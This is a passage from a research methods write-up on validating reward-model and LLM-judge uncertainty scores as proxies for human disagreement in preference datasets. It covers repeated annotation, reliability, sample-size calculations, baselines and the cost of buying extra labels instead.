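If "A" counts as 1, "B" as −1 and the other two options as 0, the covariance between people's first and second answers equals τ, persistent disagreement. Asking the same people twice therefore also works when ties are allowed. Saravanan and colleagues show that a simpler estimate, the average product of the two answers minus the squared average vote, is too low by (1 − μ²)/n on forced choices. For an even split among 20 votes, that is 0.05. The usual sample covariance, which divides by one less than the number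 of people, does not have this bias.

The study should randomize the order of the two responses each time a person compares them. Suppose an indifferent person always picks whichever response comes first. They seem to have a firm preference if the order stays the same, which makes τ too high, and seem to switch if the order is always reversed, which makes τ too low. With a fresh random order, their two answers are independent coin tosses and add nothing to τ on average.

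Annotators should not see their earlier answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when their preferences had been swapped, so a reminder could lead people to endorse an answer they would not give again. Including a few pairs of identical responses would help identify careless annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave such pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments.

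The repeats should cover hard pairs as well as easy ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions of moral choices about patients. Participants' answers were less stable when a choice involved more trade-offs, so a sample of only easy pairs would underestimate how often people change their answers.

Even with 20 returning annotators, τ has a standard error of about 0.2 for each pair. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, half of the variance in the measured values is noise, so the reliability is 0.5.

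The recommended number of annotators per item depends on the purpose. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little improvement beyond 20 when measuring polarisation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 responses per item could be the best use of a fixed budget for comparing two models. For comparing correlations, adding pairs helps more than adding annotators. Under the assumptions above, 640 pairs with 20 returning annotators are about as informative as 320 perfectly measured pairs, while 1,280 pairs with ten are about as informative as 420. The design keeps 20 annotators because testing whether a proxy predicts the size of each split requires a reasonable measurement of each pair.

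### The model scores

None of the models would train on the new votes. For each set of withheld topics, the researchers would train ten reward models on merged labels, as developers usually do, and ten on individual votes. They would calculate variance and mean entropy both for each ensemble and over dropout passes, and would measure how much an LLM judge's verdict changes over eight rewordings.

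The researchers would need to estimate each score's reliability separately. For an ensemble, they would split the ten models into two groups of five, calculate the score in each group and correlate the results across pairs. If that correlation is r, the reliability for all ten models is roughly 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.60 gives a reliability of 0.75. Repeating the dropout passes on one trained model measures only the variation from those random passes, so the researchers should also retrain the dropout model from a new starting point.

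The researchers would test the judge on two separate sets of four rewordings, with several runs of each. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a temperature of 1. The researchers should also vary any worked examples in the prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples skewed towards "yes" inflated accuracy on one question set by 26.8 percentage points. The paper recommends reporting the mean and spread over at least four sets of examples.

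### Predictions and sample size

Before collecting votes, the researchers should state which score is supposed to measure disagreement. Suppose they choose the ensemble's mean entropy and treat its variance as a measure of ignorance. They could then predict:

- Mean entropy correlates with τ at 0.40 and variance at 0.30, after correcting for noise in τ.
- Mean entropy correlates with rated difficulty at no more than 0.20.
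- Withholding a topic from training changes average mean entropy by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Developers who use spread to find disputed pairs are committed to the reverse of the first prediction.

The two correlations in the first prediction share a variable, τ, and come from the same pairs. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten tests for this situation and found five dependable with normally distributed data. Rearranging one of them, the Dunn–Clark test, gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level (two-sided):

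n = 3 + 7.85 × (2 − 2c)/(Z₁ − Z₂)²

Here Z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) for each correlation, and c is the correlation between the two estimates:

c = [r₁₂(1 − r₁² − r₂²) − ½r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂²)] / [(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

r₁ and r₂ are the two scores' correlations with τ, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For 0.40 and 0.30 with r₁₂ = 0.8, c is 0.776 and Z₁ − Z₂ is 0.114, so n is 273.

| Correlations to tell apart | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs needed |
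|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.8 | about 270 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.5 | about 660 |
| 0.283 and 0.212 | 0.8 | about 590 |
| 0.35 and 0.33 | 0.8 | about 6,850 |

Closely related scores are easier to compare because chance affects both correlations in much the same way. The third row repeats the first row's comparison with a τ that has a reliability of 0.5. Noise in the human measure more than doubles the number of pairs needed, which is the main reason for using 640. The comparison with difficulty needs about 620 pairs if the difficulty ratings have the same reliability and their true correlation with τ is 0.3.

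The last row has the same correlations as the invented matrix in the multitrait-multimethod example. A study with enough pairs could establish that difference, but a gap of 0.02 would hardly matter to a developer. Researchers can instead require the difference to exceed a set margin. The free software *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) tests this with a confidence interval. Showing that a true difference of 0.10 exceeds 0.05 takes about four times as many pairs as showing that it exceeds zero, or about 1,080 in the first row.

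These figures assume normally distributed scores and independent pairs. Variance across models is usually skewed, and in García‐Pérez's simulations some skewed distributions produced far too many false positives. The pairs aren't fully independent either, because each annotator judges several of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between models using real ratings. In one dataset, the same people had rated every comment in a batch of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy required 500 ratings when the simulation ignored these batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them.

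Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each annotator a random selection of pairs instead of a fixed batch. They should also record who gave each answer and calculate intervals by resampling both annotators and pairs. Desai and colleagues similarly resampled whole families of models when they compared benchmarks.

### Cheap baselines

A proxy is worth using only if it adds to the information a developer already has. The researchers would first predict τ from the reward margin (the average score gap), the difference in length, the topic and an LLM judge's estimate of how people would split. They would then add the proxy and measure how much the predictions improve for pairs not used in fitting.

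If the baselines explain 12% of the variance in measured τ, it would be reasonable to require the proxy to raise this to 14%. With 640 independent pairs, the study would have about a 97% chance of detecting an increase of that size. Since half of the variance in measured τ is noise, even a perfect predictor would explain only 50%.

The direct request to the judge must be designed carefully for the comparison to be fair. Ni and colleagues gave models the annotators' guidelines and asked them to consider possible disagreement. Adding five worked examples improved the variance correlation in 80% of comparisons on hate speech but only 27% on HelpSteer2. The researchers should therefore test prompts with and without examples on separate pilot pairs.

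Another baseline is to predict disagreement from the text alone. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) predicted the variance of people's ratings moderately well from the items themselves, but often underestimated disagreement on items where people held opposing views. A proxy that improved predictions for those items would be useful even if its average gain were small.

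Length counts as a baseline even where it is what people disagree about, because a developer can count words without training ten reward models.

### A ladder of claims

A proxy can support a modest claim without supporting a stronger one.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It ranks disputed pairs above chance | An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on new pairs with several votes each |
| It measures disagreement and not difficulty | A stronger correlation with τ than with rated difficulty, a stronger correlation with τ than the ignorance score has, and little change when topics are withheld |
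| It estimates the size of the split | Predicted shares that match the observed shares, including on the most divided pairs |
| It carries over | The same results with a new population, model or set of prompts, without refitting |

The lowest claim takes few resources to test. If 24% of the 640 pairs are disputed, the study could detect an AUROC as low as about 0.58. Researchers could start with the existing votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and stop there if a proxy does no better than chance.

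Estimating the size of a split is harder, because a proxy can rank pairs correctly and still get the vote shares wrong. The researchers also need to allow for chance when they score these estimates. If 30% of a population dissents, the share among 30 annotators will differ from 30% by nearly 7 percentage points on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear wrong by that much.

The last claim needs a separate test for each kind of change. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained a probe to recover preference signals missing from judges' final verdicts. The probe worked on other judges but not on other data distributions. Similarly, a proxy that works with a second reward model could fail on new prompts, and neither test would show whether it works for people in another country.

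### Correcting a proxy with a random subset

A developer who only needs an average, such as the share of disputed pairs in a dataset, doesn't need a validated proxy. Several people can label a random subset, and the developer can use those labels to correct the proxy's average over the whole dataset:

estimate = average label in the subset + λ × (average proxy in the whole dataset − average proxy in the subset)

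If the subset contains unusually many pairs with high proxy values, the second term lowers the estimate. Because the subset is random, the estimate stays unbiased even if the proxy is poor. The weight λ controls how much the proxy influences the estimate.

How many labels this saves depends on the correlation ρ between proxy and label. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that with the best weight and a very large dataset, the variance falls by a share ρ². With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 labelled pairs are as informative as about 1,100 without the proxy. With 0.5, they are as informative as about 1,330, and the proxy doubles the effective number of labels only if the correlation is above 0.7. For most correlations found so far, labelling 10% to 30% more pairs would help as much as the proxy does.

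The simplest version of the method sets λ to 1, which can make the estimate worse. For an alarm with the FER+ error rates in a dataset where 24% of pairs are disputed, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the corrected estimate would have about 38% more variance than an estimate from the labels alone. With the best value of λ, it would have about 11% less.

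The subset has to be random. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes using disagreement within a panel of models to choose texts for human review and to bound the effect of any remaining ambiguity. Those bounds depend on how well the panel detects ambiguity, and reviewing only the flagged texts can't show what the panel missed. A developer could review those texts and also label a small random sample of the rest.

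### When to buy labels instead

Unlike the correction, a few extra votes show which individual pairs are disputed. In the earlier hypothetical dataset, a split among three annotators correlated at 0.56 with true dissent. The seed ensembles in Alies and colleagues' classification experiments reached only 0.07 to 0.22 against measured disagreement. Noise in the votes lowers those figures, so the comparison is rough, but a proxy would need a much higher correlation to match two additional votes.

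The validation study's 38,400 judgments would be enough to add two votes to each of 19,200 pairs. A developer with one dataset the size of MultiPref, about 10,000 pairs, should therefore buy the extra votes instead of running the study. Two extra votes for each of the 60,000 or so pairs in UltraFeedback would cost about $28,000 in wages, roughly three times as much as the study. For a dataset that size, validation could be cheaper if the proxy turned out to be good enough for its purpose.

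Using a proxy to decide where to collect human labels does not always save money. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) compared rules for choosing which human judgments to collect on MT-Bench. One rule that used an LLM judge's scores reduced the cost, but another that used the variance of those scores cost more than a rule that ignored the judge.

The case for validating a proxy is strongest in online training, where a language model keeps producing new pairs and people can't vote on them all. The responses and often the reward model also change during training, so a correlation measured at the start may not last. To check, the developer could regularly draw 500 random pairs, have two people make a forced choice on each, and have one of them answer again a few days later. Those 1,500 judgments would cost about $350. If the two people differ on 30% of pairs and the same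 person's answers differ on 20%, average τ is 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.1.
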